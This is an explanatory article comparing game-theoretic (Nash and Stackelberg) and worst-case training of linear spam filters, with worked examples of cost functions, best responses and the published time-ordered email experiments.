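# Do Spam and Malware Classifiers Trained as Nash or Stackelberg Players Perform Better?

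## How a classifier is trained as a player in a game

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, or malicious and harmless software. Engineers usually build one with machine learning. They collect labelled examples, and a training procedure finds the settings that sort those examples best. The standard procedures assume that future items will come from the same distribution as the examples. That assumption fails in spam filtering and malware detection because the people who write spam and malware know about the filters and change what they send.

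One approach to adversarial classification treats training as a game between a learner, which picks a classifier, and a data generator, which picks a change to the data. Each tries to keep its own loss low. The designer computes an equilibrium of this game and uses the learner's part of it as the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began this line of work by treating spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary that is penalized for every change to a message. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer gave the game its usual mathematical form in papers from 2009, 2011 and 2012, the last with Christian Kanzow. Most of the experiments testing whether these filters catch more spam than ordinary filters, or than filters trained for the worst case, date from 2009 to 2016.

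### Why future email differs from the training email

Some of the difference has nothing to do with filters and comes from change over time, which researchers call concept drift. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives the example of the word "hurricane", which may mark spam very reliably in one training set and be useless or absent a little later. Drift continues to make filters less effective, and *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) describes phishing detectors that slowly become obsolete as phishing methods change.

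Spammers cause the rest of the difference deliberately. They learned early to insert innocent words into their messages and to break up telltale ones with stray punctuation, and when engineers taught filters to catch these tricks, the spammers moved on to others. Many design templates to score low with popular filters, then use a botnet of hijacked computers to fill them in and send them. Dalvi and colleagues point out that ordinary methods for concept drift let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier. A prediction game models that dependence. It does not model changes unrelated to the classifier, such as the hurricane season, although a test on real email from later years contains both kinds of change.

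### How a linear filter scores an email

The filters in these experiments represent an email as a bag of words. The designer lists every distinct term in the collection and turns each email into a vector with a 1 for every term it contains and a 0 for every other term. The vector does not record word order or repetition. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) listed 541,713 terms for 169,612 emails from an email service provider, after removing terms that occurred only once.

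A linear classifier gives each term a weight, and the weights form a vector w. The score of an email x, written w·x, is the sum of the weights of its terms. A positive score means spam and a negative score means legitimate mail. Suppose "free" has weight 0.9, "pills" 1.4, "meeting" −1.1 and "minutes" −1.3. An email containing "free" and "pills" scores 2.3, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "minutes", the score drops to −0.1 and the email gets through. Training means choosing w, and a game-theoretic learner must choose it to account for a spammer who will change emails in this way.

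### The two cost functions

Brückner and colleagues let a single data generator stand for all senders of email together, honest and abusive, because they model the contest between recipient and senders and leave out the competition of senders with one another. Let xᵢ be one of n training emails, yᵢ its label (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate), and x′ᵢ the same email after the data generator has changed it. The subscript −1 marks the learner and +1 the data generator. (The 2009 paper has these signs the other way round.) The costs are then

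learner: Σᵢ c₋₁,ᵢ ℓ₋₁(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ₋₁ · ½‖w‖²

data generator: Σᵢ c₊₁,ᵢ ℓ₊₁(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ₊₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Each line is a weighted loss plus a regulariser, which penalises extreme choices. The learner's loss ℓ₋₁ grows when the filter misclassifies a changed email. The regulariser grows with the size of the filter's weights, which discourages it from relying too heavily on a few words. The parameter ρ₋₁ sets the strength of this penalty.

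The spammer's loss ℓ₊₁ measures the harm from a high score, since a blocked message earns nothing. The regulariser penalises rewriting. A spammer can always get through by sending an innocuous note, but that note no longer sells anything, so the regulariser uses the squared distance between the old email and the new one to approximate how much of the message is lost. The attacker-cost parameter ρ₊₁ sets the weight of this penalty. A small value describes a strong attacker who can rewrite almost freely, and a very large value describes one who hardly changes anything.

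The factors c₋₁,ᵢ and c₊₁,ᵢ are the weights each player gives to each email, and each player's weights sum to 1. An email provider might give a lost business letter far more weight than a piece of spam in the inbox. Brückner and colleagues had no information about the real weights, so they set every factor to 1/n in their tests on email.

The changed emails x′ᵢ are the learner's estimate of what the training emails would look like after the senders had reacted, and the learner uses them only to choose w. The test emails are real ones that arrive later, from senders who do not know about the game.

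### Ordinary, worst-case and equilibrium training

Ordinary training ignores the data generator and sets x′ᵢ = xᵢ. Its two standard forms are the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. The SVM uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yz), which penalizes every email whose score z is not at least 1 on the correct side. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−yz)), which falls smoothly as the score moves toward the correct side.

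Worst-case training, also called minimax, assumes that the opponent will pick whichever permitted change hurts the learner most, and minimises the learner's loss under that change. This makes the contest a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. Brückner and colleagues object that a fraudster's profit is not the exact opposite of an email provider's aim, which is to catch much spam with almost no false alarms, and that a worst-case learner therefore often prepares for attacks nobody would bother to make. But Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) that minimax training gives a learner who knows nothing about the opponent's goals the lowest upper bound on its loss.

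Equilibrium training assumes instead that the data generator minimises its own cost function, regardless of the effect on the learner. The Nash and Stackelberg models both assume this but differ in the order of moves. In the Nash game, both players move at once. Each knows the other's cost function but not the other's move, and an equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player can lower its own cost by switching alone. In the Stackelberg game, the learner moves first and commits to w. The data generator sees w and makes its best response, the change that minimises its cost given w, and the learner chooses w in anticipation of this. If several responses minimise the data generator's cost, the learner prepares for the one that gives the learner the highest cost.

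The Stackelberg game comes from economics, where a leading firm sets its output before its rivals do. Researchers still study it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats it as a special case of predictions that change the data they are about. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) keeps the 2011 set-up, in which a learner commits to a linear predictor and a data provider shifts the features subject to a penalty. It uses squared error as the learner's loss.

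Neither order of moves fits email exactly. Providers do not publish their filters, so it is pessimistic to assume that a spammer knows w fully. But a spammer can send trial messages and see which ones arrive, so the assumption of simultaneous moves does not hold. Brückner and colleagues add that if the provider keeps retraining on whatever the spammers send, the situation looks more like the simultaneous game played repeatedly.

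They argue that it is rational for an opponent to play a Nash equilibrium only under four conditions:

- both players move simultaneously;
- both know both cost functions and all the moves open to either side;
- both act rationally, in the sense of securing their own lowest cost;
- exactly one equilibrium exists, which they prove for sufficiently large ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁ with an argument that replaces a flawed one from 2009.

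The last condition, a unique equilibrium, matters because if the learner plays its half of one equilibrium and the data generator plays its half of another, both can suffer arbitrarily large losses. The data generator must also be rational, because an opponent willing to hurt itself to hurt the learner can leave a Nash learner worse off than a worst-case learner. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, say that a Nash strategy may be a poor choice for the learner when the conditions fail, and they offer the Stackelberg model as the less demanding alternative. It still requires a rational data generator with a known cost function, but it allows the generator to have seen the filter and does not need a unique equilibrium.

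At least the second condition is doubtful in real email, because no provider knows what a spammer pays to reword a message, let alone what "all senders together" pay. This weakens the theoretical argument for the Nash move, but the resulting filter may still work well, since a classifier can benefit from a rough guess about how spam will change.

### The data generator's best response

With a squared-distance cost, one can work out the data generator's best response by hand. Its cost is a sum over emails, and each changed email appears only in its own terms, so the emails separate. For a single email x the data generator minimises

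c₊₁ ℓ₊₁(w·x′) + (ρ₊₁/n) · ½‖x′ − x‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to x′ to zero gives

c₊₁ ℓ′₊₁(w·x′) w + (ρ₊₁/n)(x′ − x) = 0

and therefore

x′ = x + τw, with τ = −(n/ρ₊₁) c₊₁ ℓ′₊₁(w·x′).

Here ℓ′₊₁ is the slope of the loss. Every email moves along w, the direction in which the score changes fastest, because movement perpendicular to w would increase the data generator's penalty without changing the score. The data generator reduces each spam term in proportion to its weight and adds each innocent term in proportion to the size of its negative weight. The new score is w·x + τ‖w‖².

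The simplest case is the linear loss ℓ₊₁ = z, whose slope is 1 everywhere, so each extra point of score adds the same amount to the data generator's loss. With equal instance weights c₊₁ = 1/n, the factor n cancels and τ = −1/ρ₊₁. If ρ₊₁ = 8 and ‖w‖² = 4, then τ = −1/8 and every score falls by 4/8 = 0.5. A spam email that scored 0.3 now scores −0.2 and gets through, one that scored 2.3 falls to 1.8 and stays blocked, and a legitimate email at −1 moves to −1.5. Leaving out the common factor 1/n, the change lowers the data generator's loss on each email by 0.5 and adds a rewriting penalty of 8 · ½ · (1/8)² · 4 = 0.25. Any further change would add more to the penalty than it took off the loss.

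A linear loss makes every sender change by the same amount, including honest senders whose mail was never in danger of being filtered. A logistic loss, ℓ₊₁ = log(1 + e^z), avoids this because its slope is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones. The equation for τ now has τ on both sides and must be solved numerically. With the same ‖w‖² and ρ₊₁, an email's score falls by about 0.41 if it starts at 2 and by about 0.02 if it starts at −3. Senders whose mail already arrives safely have almost no reason to change it, so most legitimate email stays nearly the same even though the model allows honest senders to rewrite theirs.

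The formula also shows how the Nash and Stackelberg learners differ. At a Nash equilibrium, the data generator's move satisfies the same equation, but the learner treats the changed emails as fixed when it compares values of w. A Stackelberg learner moves first and accounts for how the changed emails depend on w. In the linear example, doubling all the weights doubles every original score, but it raises ‖w‖² from 4 to 16 and the shift from 0.5 to 2. The shift grows because larger weights give the data generator more to gain from each change.

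This neat solution depends on allowing impossible emails, since an email shifted by −w/8 contains fractions of some words and negative amounts of others. Brückner and colleagues expect this to make a filter somewhat more defensive than it should be, though still less defensive than worst-case training would make it.

### The models that the experiments compare

Nash logistic regression gives both players a logistic loss. The learner's loss penalizes wrong decisions, and the data generator's loss penalizes high scores whatever the true label. The Nash SVM has the same structure but uses a "trigonometric" loss, a smooth variant of the hinge loss, because the proofs require a twice-differentiable loss. To separate the effect of this loss from the effect of the game, Brückner and colleagues also trained an SVM with the trigonometric loss and no opponent.

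The 2009 paper has two earlier versions of the game, in which the data generator may alter only spam and may raise or lower each word's value by at most half. One is a Nash model with logistic losses. The other, called "Minimax", gives the data generator the negative of the learner's loss. Despite its name, it is an equilibrium model, because the data generator is still penalized for its changes.

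Invar-SVM ("SVM with invariances") is the usual worst-case learner. It grew out of work by Globerson and Roweis, in which an opponent deletes the K words in each email that contribute most to a correct decision. *Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, widened the set of attacks by letting the opponent rescale up to K word counts within fixed limits, with deletion as the special case of scaling to zero. The opponent incurs no penalty for changes within these limits. The 2012 experiments used deletion, with K = 25 words per spam email, while the 2009 and 2011 experiments used scaling, so the name covers two slightly different baselines.

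The three Stackelberg models of 2011 all use a logistic loss for the learner but differ in the data generator's loss. With worst-case loss, the data generator's goal is the opposite of the learner's, and the model would reduce to an SVM for invariances if the learner used hinge loss instead. With linear loss, the data generator's loss rises at a constant rate with the score, as in the worked example, and pairing this with hinge loss for the learner yields a known variant of the SVM with uneven margins. With logistic loss, the data generator gains almost nothing by further lowering the score of an email that is already safely delivered. This last version is the hardest to train. Stackelberg problems are generally very hard to solve exactly, and Brückner and Scheffer rewrote this one so that standard software finds a solution that is at least locally optimal.

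### Features, metrics and the order of the emails

Half a million word weights are too many to handle comfortably when each model trains on 400 emails. The 2011 and 2012 experiments therefore pass every email through a kernel PCA map. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two emails, and here it is simply the number of distinct terms they share. For n training emails one collects all the pairwise similarities in a matrix K and decomposes it as K = VΛVᵀ, where V holds its eigenvectors and Λ its eigenvalues. The map sends an email x to

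φ(x) = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ [k(x₁, x), …, k(xₙ, x)]

Each email is represented by a list of at most n numbers, computed from the nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the n training emails. The inner products of these lists reproduce the similarities exactly, so a linear classifier can use 400 coordinates instead of 541,713 without losing anything. The data generator also changes emails in these coordinates. A changed point need not match any email that a person could write, and training does not require finding one.

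The later papers report the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged emails that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags). If 100 emails are spam and a filter flags 90 emails, 80 of them spam, then precision is 0.89, recall is 0.80 and the F-measure is 0.84. The 2009 paper reports the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random spam email scores higher than a random legitimate one. Unlike the AUC, the F-measure depends on the score above which the filter flags an email.

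In the linear-loss example, every score falls by 0.5. This doesn't change the order of the emails, so the AUC stays the same, but spam that scored between 0 and 0.5 now gets past a filter with a threshold of zero, and the F-measure drops. A learner who anticipates this uniform shift can improve the F-measure without improving the ranking.

All three papers train on the oldest emails and test on later ones in order of arrival. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer set aside the 4,000 oldest emails of each collection and drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from them, repeating the draw twenty times. They trained each model on every draw and calculated its F-measure on twenty consecutive blocks of later mail. This kind of test needs true delivery dates, and in 2009 they had rejected the standard TREC collections, which come from a US text-retrieval programme, because the spam in them had fabricated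 ones. The later papers do include the 2007 TREC collection.

Malware researchers have since made the time-ordered split a norm. *TESSERACT* (2024) summarizes a classifier's decay as the area under its performance curve over time, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that any study making claims about future performance should train only on samples that predate its test samples. The email experiments had met that standard years earlier. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) points out that results for Android malware detectors can change with the years chosen for training and testing, which it calls "temporal luck". The email experiments are weaker on this point because all twenty draws come from the same early stretch of each collection. Their error bars reflect which emails the learner was trained on, but not how much the result would change with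 a different starting date.

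## The case for equilibrium training: results on email sorted by date

### What a spammer gains by rewriting

A spammer makes money when messages arrive and some readers respond, and harming the filter earns nothing in itself. The case for equilibrium training rests on this difference, which Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), explains most fully, bringing the joint work together. Spammers typically rent a botnet, send a batch of messages and try to earn as much as possible from that one campaign, so Brückner treats each campaign as a separate game. A spammer would not accept a failed campaign today to mislead the filter next month, and a provider cannot let its filter perform worse today to get a better one later.

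A worst-case learner trains against an opponent whose incentives differ from a real spammer's. Suppose the learner uses the logistic loss, so that a spam email with score z gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−z)). An opponent trying to raise this loss gains about 1/(1 + e^z) for each point it takes off the score. That gain is 0.05 for a blocked email with a score of 3 and 0.95 for a delivered one with a score of −3, so the opponent would put most of its effort into lowering the scores of spam that already gets through. With the delivery-based loss log(1 + e^z), the gains are 0.95 at a score of 3 and 0.05 at −3, so the opponent would, like a real spammer, focus on getting blocked email delivered.

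Invar-SVM is pessimistic in another way, because it assumes that its opponent faces no penalty for changes within the permitted limit. The opponent therefore makes almost as many changes as it can. In the 2012 experiments of Brückner and colleagues, it deleted an average of 24 to 25 of the permitted 25 words from each spam email, whether or not the remaining text could still sell anything.

A filter trained against an unrealistic opponent can still work well. If the argument about motives is right, equilibrium training should do better on later mail, and the experiments test whether it does.

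### When every email counts the same

The first test, from 2009, only partially supported the argument. Brückner and Scheffer used two collections of email. The public one held 65,000 messages from 2000 to 2002, taken from the mail of the energy company Enron, the SpamAssassin filter project, several mailing lists and a spam trap, a set of addresses that exists only to attract spam. The private one held 40,000 messages from 2000 to 2007. In each of 50 runs of the time-ordered test, they trained a filter on 200 messages drawn from the 6,000 oldest and tested it on all later messages. They then averaged the AUC.

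Both game models, Nash and "Minimax", ranked later spam above later legitimate mail significantly better than the ordinary SVM and logistic regression did. So did Invar-SVM, the only other method that allows for changes in the data. Nash and Minimax also did better than Invar-SVM, which Brückner and Scheffer attribute to the squared-distance penalty on rewriting.

The Minimax game model did slightly better than the Nash model on the public mail, and the two did not differ significantly on the private mail. This is a problem for the argument that giving the data generator a realistic motive makes a better filter. Minimax gives the generator the exact opposite of the learner's loss, so Nash, with its more realistic motive, should have done better if the argument were right.

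A theorem in the same paper helps to explain the result. When the two players' losses are opposites and the game has exactly one equilibrium, the learner can find its move by solving a single problem:

minimise over w, and maximise over the changed emails x′: Σᵢ ℓ₋₁(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + Ω₋₁(w) − Ω₊₁(x, x′)

Here Ω₋₁ is the penalty on large weights and Ω₊₁ is the data generator's penalty for rewriting. The last term makes the data generator stop when further changes would increase its penalty more than the learner's loss. Invar-SVM instead sets a fixed limit on changes. Minimax and Nash both penalize rewriting and differ only in the data generator's objective. The 2009 result suggests that this penalty accounted for most of the gain over Invar-SVM. Brückner and Scheffer's explanation is that the two sides' losses were opposites in this setting, so Nash could not gain an advantage over Minimax.

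The differences were also small. The AUC axes in the published plots run from 0.98 to 1 for the public mail and from 0.985 to 1 for the private mail, so no two methods appear to be more than about 0.02 apart. Even the weakest filter ranked a random spam email above a random legitimate one about 98 times out of 100.

### When storage costs separate the two sides

Brückner and Scheffer then built a setting in which the players' interests clearly differ. An email provider can delete detected spam after a waiting period but must store everything else, so they weighted the learner's loss on each email by its file size. The spammer does not care how much disk space a message uses, so the data generator's loss gave every spam email a weight of 1 and every legitimate email a weight of 0.

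At different filter thresholds, the test measured the share of legitimate mail delivered and the storage the provider needed. Blocking more mail reduces storage but can also block legitimate messages. A better filter needs less storage to deliver the same share of legitimate mail.

Nash training with these weights did better than every other method at almost all thresholds, often by several standard errors. Brückner and Scheffer also trained an ordinary SVM and logistic regression with the same file-size weights, and these did better than their unweighted versions but worse than Nash. This is the most informative comparison because the weighted methods all had the same information about file sizes, which suggests that modelling the opponent helped.

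The comparison with Minimax and Invar-SVM is harder to interpret. Brückner and Scheffer trained both methods without file sizes, arguing that neither can represent different costs for the two sides. But Minimax could have used file sizes for both players, assuming that spammers care about them too, and the experiment did not test that version. Some of Nash's lead over Minimax may therefore come simply from its use of file sizes.

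This experiment comes closest to the situation Nash training was designed for. The 2011 and 2012 papers did not repeat it and again gave every email the same weight.

### Four corpora and a shared test

The later papers use four larger email corpora. The first comes from an email service provider. The second combines messages from public computing mailing lists with spam that the spam trap received in the same years. The third contains newsletters, spam and other mail belonging to the researchers. The fourth is the 2007 TREC spam corpus.

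| Corpus | Emails | Distinct terms | Period | Average length of a test slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email service provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 | about 7 weeks |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 | about 4 months |
| Private mail | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 | about 3 months |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 | about 4 days |

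The last column follows from the protocol, which divides all the mail after the 4,000 oldest emails into 20 consecutive slices. On the mailing-list corpus, a filter trained on the earliest mail has to classify messages that arrive up to seven years later.

The filters are not retrained during this time, so the test measures how well they keep working without updates. This is harsher than ordinary practice, where a provider can keep adding new mail to the training set. But it suits the question, because equilibrium training is supposed to prepare a filter for changes that do not appear in its training data.

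The corpora also differ in realism. The provider's corpus is closest to the intended use. In the mailing-list corpus, spam and legitimate mail come from different sources, so a filter may learn to recognise the source as well as the spam.

### Counting significant wins

The 2011 and 2012 papers summarise their results as pairs of numbers such as 69:6. The researchers compare two methods on one slice at a time. Each method has 20 filters, trained on the same 20 draws, which gives 20 pairs of F-measures. If a paired t-test at the 5% level shows that the average difference is too large to be a likely result of chance, the method with the higher average F-measure wins that slice. Four corpora with 20 slices each give 80 comparisons, so 69:6 means 69 wins, 6 losses and 5 slices without a significant difference.

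These counts measure how consistently one method leads, but they are a poor measure of how far ahead it is. If the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 0.01, an average lead of 0.005 counts as one win, and so does an average lead of 0.1. In 80 comparisons between two equally good methods, chance alone would produce about four significant results, roughly two in each direction, so a handful of losses means little. The 20 slices of a corpus are also not independent tests, because the same 20 filters produce the results on all of them.

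With these limits in mind, the main comparisons are:

| Opponent | Stackelberg, logistic loss (2011) | Nash logistic regression (2011) | Nash logistic regression (2012) | Nash SVM (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69:6 | 72:0 | 57:8 | 65:2 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57:5 | 72:0 | 59:5 | 71:2 |
| Invar-SVM | 30:18 | 40:6 | 57:5 | 57:3 |

In every row, the game models win more comparisons than they lose. Their lead over ordinary training is large in both years, but their lead over Invar-SVM is much smaller in 2011 than in 2012. The two papers also rank the baselines differently, a problem for the discussion of tuning.

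### Whether the order of moves matters

The Stackelberg model is safer in theory because it rests on weaker assumptions than the Nash model. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) emphasise that the Stackelberg model with logistic loss has more wins than losses against every other method. But it beat Nash logistic regression by only 16 wins to 14, with no significant difference on the other 50 of the 80 slices. Nash logistic regression also did better than the Stackelberg model against all three baselines, and it lost no significant comparisons with the ordinary baselines.

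The 30 significant differences between the two game models are far more than chance would produce, so the models are probably not equivalent. Each seems to do better on some stretches of mail, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer the Stackelberg model in general. Brückner's thesis repeats the Stackelberg comparison with the deletion version of Invar-SVM and reports 63:5 against the ordinary SVM and 56:1 against Invar-SVM, but it includes no new direct comparison with the Nash model.

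The three Stackelberg models of 2011 differ only in the data generator's loss, which had a much larger effect than the order of moves. The logistic-loss model beat the worst-case-loss model 48:9, and the linear-loss model beat it 46:17. These comparisons are the most direct test of the argument about motives in the three papers, and they support it.

Two features of the worst-case-loss model make that support weaker than it looks from the counts. First, its training problem does not meet the conditions under which Brückner and Scheffer can guarantee that standard software finds a good solution, so the model may have lost partly because it was hard to train. Second, the 2011 game allows changes to legitimate mail as well as spam. A data generator with the opposite of the learner's loss would rewrite legitimate mail to look like spam. No legitimate sender wants that, so a learner that prepares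 for it wastes effort. The 2009 version allowed changes only to spam, which may be one reason its Minimax model performed about as well as Nash.

### Whether the gain comes from the opponent

A game model differs from an ordinary classifier in more than one way, so better performance alone does not show that modelling the opponent helped. The 2012 experiments include a useful control, the SVM with the trigonometric loss and no opponent.

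The control, which uses the Nash SVM's loss without the data generator, lost to the ordinary SVM 53 times and never won. The Nash SVM beat the control 74:2 and the ordinary SVM 65:2. The new loss therefore hurt performance when used alone, and the gain came from the game. Similarly, Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression 59:5, with the same learner's loss in both. The Nash SVM was slightly ahead of Nash logistic regression, at 30:22.

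The evidence against worst-case training is less stable. An earlier version of the 2012 paper by Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer uses a different worst-case baseline, FDROP, which comes from the original feature-deletion method of Globerson and Roweis. Like the Invar-SVM of the published paper, FDROP prepares for the deletion of up to 25 words from each spam email. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than FDROP on 22 slices and significantly worse on 4, with no significant difference on the other 54. Against Invar-SVM, it was significantly better on 57 slices and significantly worse on 5. Its counts against the ordinary SVM and logistic regression are the same in both versions.

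Nash training beat both worst-case learners, but the size of its lead depended heavily on which one it was compared with. In the earlier version's results, the two approaches were indistinguishable on about two thirds of the slices.

### How large the gaps are

The papers plot the F-measures of the time-ordered test as curves and give no table of them, so the sizes of the gaps between filters are harder to state than the numbers of wins. Judging by the axis ranges of the plots in Brückner's thesis, any two filters differ by at most about 0.18 on the provider's mail (0.76 to 0.94), 0.09 on the mailing lists (0.88 to 0.97), 0.27 on the private mail (0.70 to 0.97) and 0.05 on TREC 2007 (0.94 to 0.99).

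The typical gaps must be smaller than these limits, since each scale also has to cover every filter's rise and fall over time. Brückner and colleagues describe the Nash models' advantage as clearest on the provider's mail. They give numbers for the gaps between Nash and ordinary filters only in a separate test against a simulated spammer, where the Nash filters lead by 0.004 to 0.018 when the spammer plays the modelled move.

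According to Brückner's thesis, spam makes up between 65% and 77% of the emails in the corpora. A filter that flagged every email as spam would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of spam, which gives an F-measure between 0.79 and 0.87. The lower parts of the scales for the provider's mail and the private mail fall into this range, so an F-measure of 0.80 there can describe a useless filter.

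### The near-tie on TREC 2007

On three of the corpora, the game models did clearly better than the ordinary baselines. On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well, with a slight advantage for some of the game models. Brückner and colleagues believe this is because the TREC mail covers only about three months, so the training and test emails follow nearly the same distribution. In that case, training for a change in distribution has little advantage over ordinary training, which assumes there is no change.

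The tie was not complete. In 2011, Nash logistic regression won 72 comparisons against the ordinary SVM. The other three corpora have only 60 slices between them, so at least 12 of the wins came from the 20 slices of TREC 2007. The Nash filter was ahead on most of the TREC slices, but by margins too small to matter much in the plots. A count of wins gives a lead of a fraction of a percentage point the same weight as a large one.

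The explanation is plausible and fits the idea that equilibrium training helps when the data change. But it rests on a single short corpus, which also differs from the others in its senders and recipients. A stronger test would check whether the advantage also disappears on a three-month piece of the provider's mail. The explanation also leaves open whether the game models cope with spammers' reactions or with ordinary drift, since either would make a long corpus harder than a short one.

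### Learners that can see the later mail

Brückner's thesis reports another relevant experiment on the same corpora. An email provider does not always have to classify a message when it arrives. Mail that comes in overnight may wait until the recipient checks it in the morning, and by then the provider has a large sample of new, unlabelled messages. It could use this sample to adapt its filter to the mail it is about to sort.

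The usual way to do so is to give each training email a weight

κ(x) = p_later(x) / p_training(x)

which is the probability of such an email in the later mail divided by its probability in the training mail. Training emails that resemble the new mail then count for more. Brückner compared four ways of estimating these weights. For each of the 20 slices, every method received 400 labelled emails from the oldest part of the corpus and 400 unlabelled ones from the slice itself.

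The weighted filters did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression only on the mailing lists. Brückner suggests that the old mail lacked the information the filters needed. If the early spam advertises watches and the later spam advertises drugs, no weighting of the watch advertisements will teach a filter to recognise the drug advertisements. Most of the methods also reduced the effective size of the training set, typically by 20% to 50%, because they gave large weights to a few emails.

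The comparison favours equilibrium training. The game models were trained without the later mail, yet they beat ordinary training on corpora where most of the methods that used that mail did not. Training on simulated new versions of old emails may prepare a classifier for mail that no selection of the old emails resembles. However, Brückner ran the two kinds of experiment separately, with different test samples and features, so there is no direct count of wins between them.

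### The cost of training at scale

The experiments used small training sets partly because equilibrium training is slow. In 2012, one of the two algorithms for finding the Nash equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as the corresponding ordinary training. Brückner notes that real spam filters learn from millions of emails with hundreds of thousands of terms, and that not all of the methods can be used directly at that scale. Equilibrium training's lead over ordinary training also shrank as the training set grew.

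Later work has made progress on computing the equilibrium. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* compares solvers for the squared-error version of the game, and in its tests the best values that three of them reach agree to within a few parts per million. One of its comparisons uses BlogFeedback, a data set about blog posts. Such tests show that a solver finds the equilibrium, but they do not measure whether a filter trained this way catches more spam.

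## The case for training against the worst case

A solver finds the equilibrium of the game the designer wrote down, and the designer has to guess the spammer's costs. Advocates of worst-case training want a filter whose protection does not depend on that guess.

### A guarantee that does not depend on motives

Globerson, Roweis, Teo and Smola take this position in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). They admit that spammers may not know the details of the filter and so may have less power than the opponent in their model. They accept this exaggeration because a filter that withstands the worst permitted attack also withstands every other permitted attack.

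Let S(x) be the set of permitted versions of an email x. For every x′ in S(x),

ℓ(w·x′, y) ≤ max over x″ in S(x) of ℓ(w·x″, y)

Worst-case training makes the right-hand side of the inequality small across the training emails. The inequality holds whether the attacker is greedy, careless or spiteful. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, prove a version for new emails, as long as these come from the same source as the training emails and the attacker stays within the limit.

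Worst-case training also protects against drift, which a prediction game does not model. If a word disappears from spam because its topic is no longer in the news, the effect on the filter is the same as if a spammer had deleted it.

An equilibrium learner keeps its loss small for the one change it predicts, but the loss may be much larger for other changes. In the earlier linear-loss example, the learner assumes that the attacker-cost parameter ρ₊₁ is 8, and ‖w‖² = 4, so it predicts that every score will fall by 0.5. Under that prediction, a spam email that scores 1.5 falls to 1.0 and is still caught. If the true ρ₊₁ is 2, scores fall by 2, and the email reaches the inbox with a score of −0.5.

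Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a related problem, in which people change their own data to get a favourable decision from a classifier. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, even a slight error in the assumed cost of these changes can leave the classifier with only trivial accuracy in the worst case.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Half of a lender's applicants deserve a loan and score 0.05, the other half score 0, and the lender believes that applicants can raise their scores by at most 1.00. A threshold of 1.02 then separates the groups perfectly. If applicants can actually raise their scores by 1.03, everyone passes and the lender is right only half the time. The collapse requires two almost identical groups, so the theorem does not show that spam filters fail this way. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld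 are also concerned with settings such as public policy, where a designer gets only one attempt, whereas an email provider can retrain.

Their remedy combines the two approaches. The learner still assumes a rational opponent but prepares for the worst cost function in a set of plausible ones. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) has the same idea in the form

minimise over f, and maximise over c in C: Σᵢ L(Δ(xᵢ; f, c), yᵢ, f)

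where L is the learner's loss, Δ(xᵢ; f, c) is the best response to classifier f by someone with cost function c, and C contains the designer's best estimate and its neighbours.

Worst-case training also has an unknown, the limit on how many words a spammer can change, which someone has to choose. A guarantee against 25 deleted words doesn't cover 30, but setting the limit too high reduces accuracy. The chapter in *Dataset Shift* acknowledges that worst-case training can do worse than an ordinary SVM when nobody deletes anything or when the training set is large. It addresses this by choosing the limit through cross-validation, with zero as one of the options. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether it is easier to estimate how many words a spammer can change or how much each change hurts the spammer.

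### How Invar-SVM finds the worst case

The deletion version works with the margin y(w·x), which measures how far an email's score lies on the correct side of zero. Word j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to it. The opponent hurts the learner most by deleting the K words with the largest contributions. If s is their sum, the worst-case hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

and training chooses the w that minimises ½‖w‖² plus a constant C times the sum of these losses.

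Suppose the opponent can delete up to K = 2 words from a five-word spam email whose weights are "pills" 1.4, "free" 0.9, "offer" 0.6, "order" 0.5 and "meeting" −1.1. The email scores 2.3, so its ordinary hinge loss is zero and it has no effect on the weights an ordinary SVM learns. The opponent deletes "pills" and "free", which together contribute 2.3, and keeps "meeting" because deleting it would raise the score. The remaining words score 0, so the worst-case loss is 1.

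The learner now adjusts its weights using only the remaining words. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, a step of 0.1 raises "offer" to 0.7, "order" to 0.6 and "meeting" to −1.0, while "pills" and "free" do not change. The remaining words then score 0.3, and the loss falls to 0.7. Repeating such steps over many emails spreads the weight more evenly. If all four spam words had a weight of 0.85, the email would still score 2.3, but deleting any two of them would leave a score of 0.6 and a loss of only 0.4. The ordinary penalty on ‖w‖² also favours even weights, but Globerson and Roweis point out that it does so without regard to which deletions would do the most damage.

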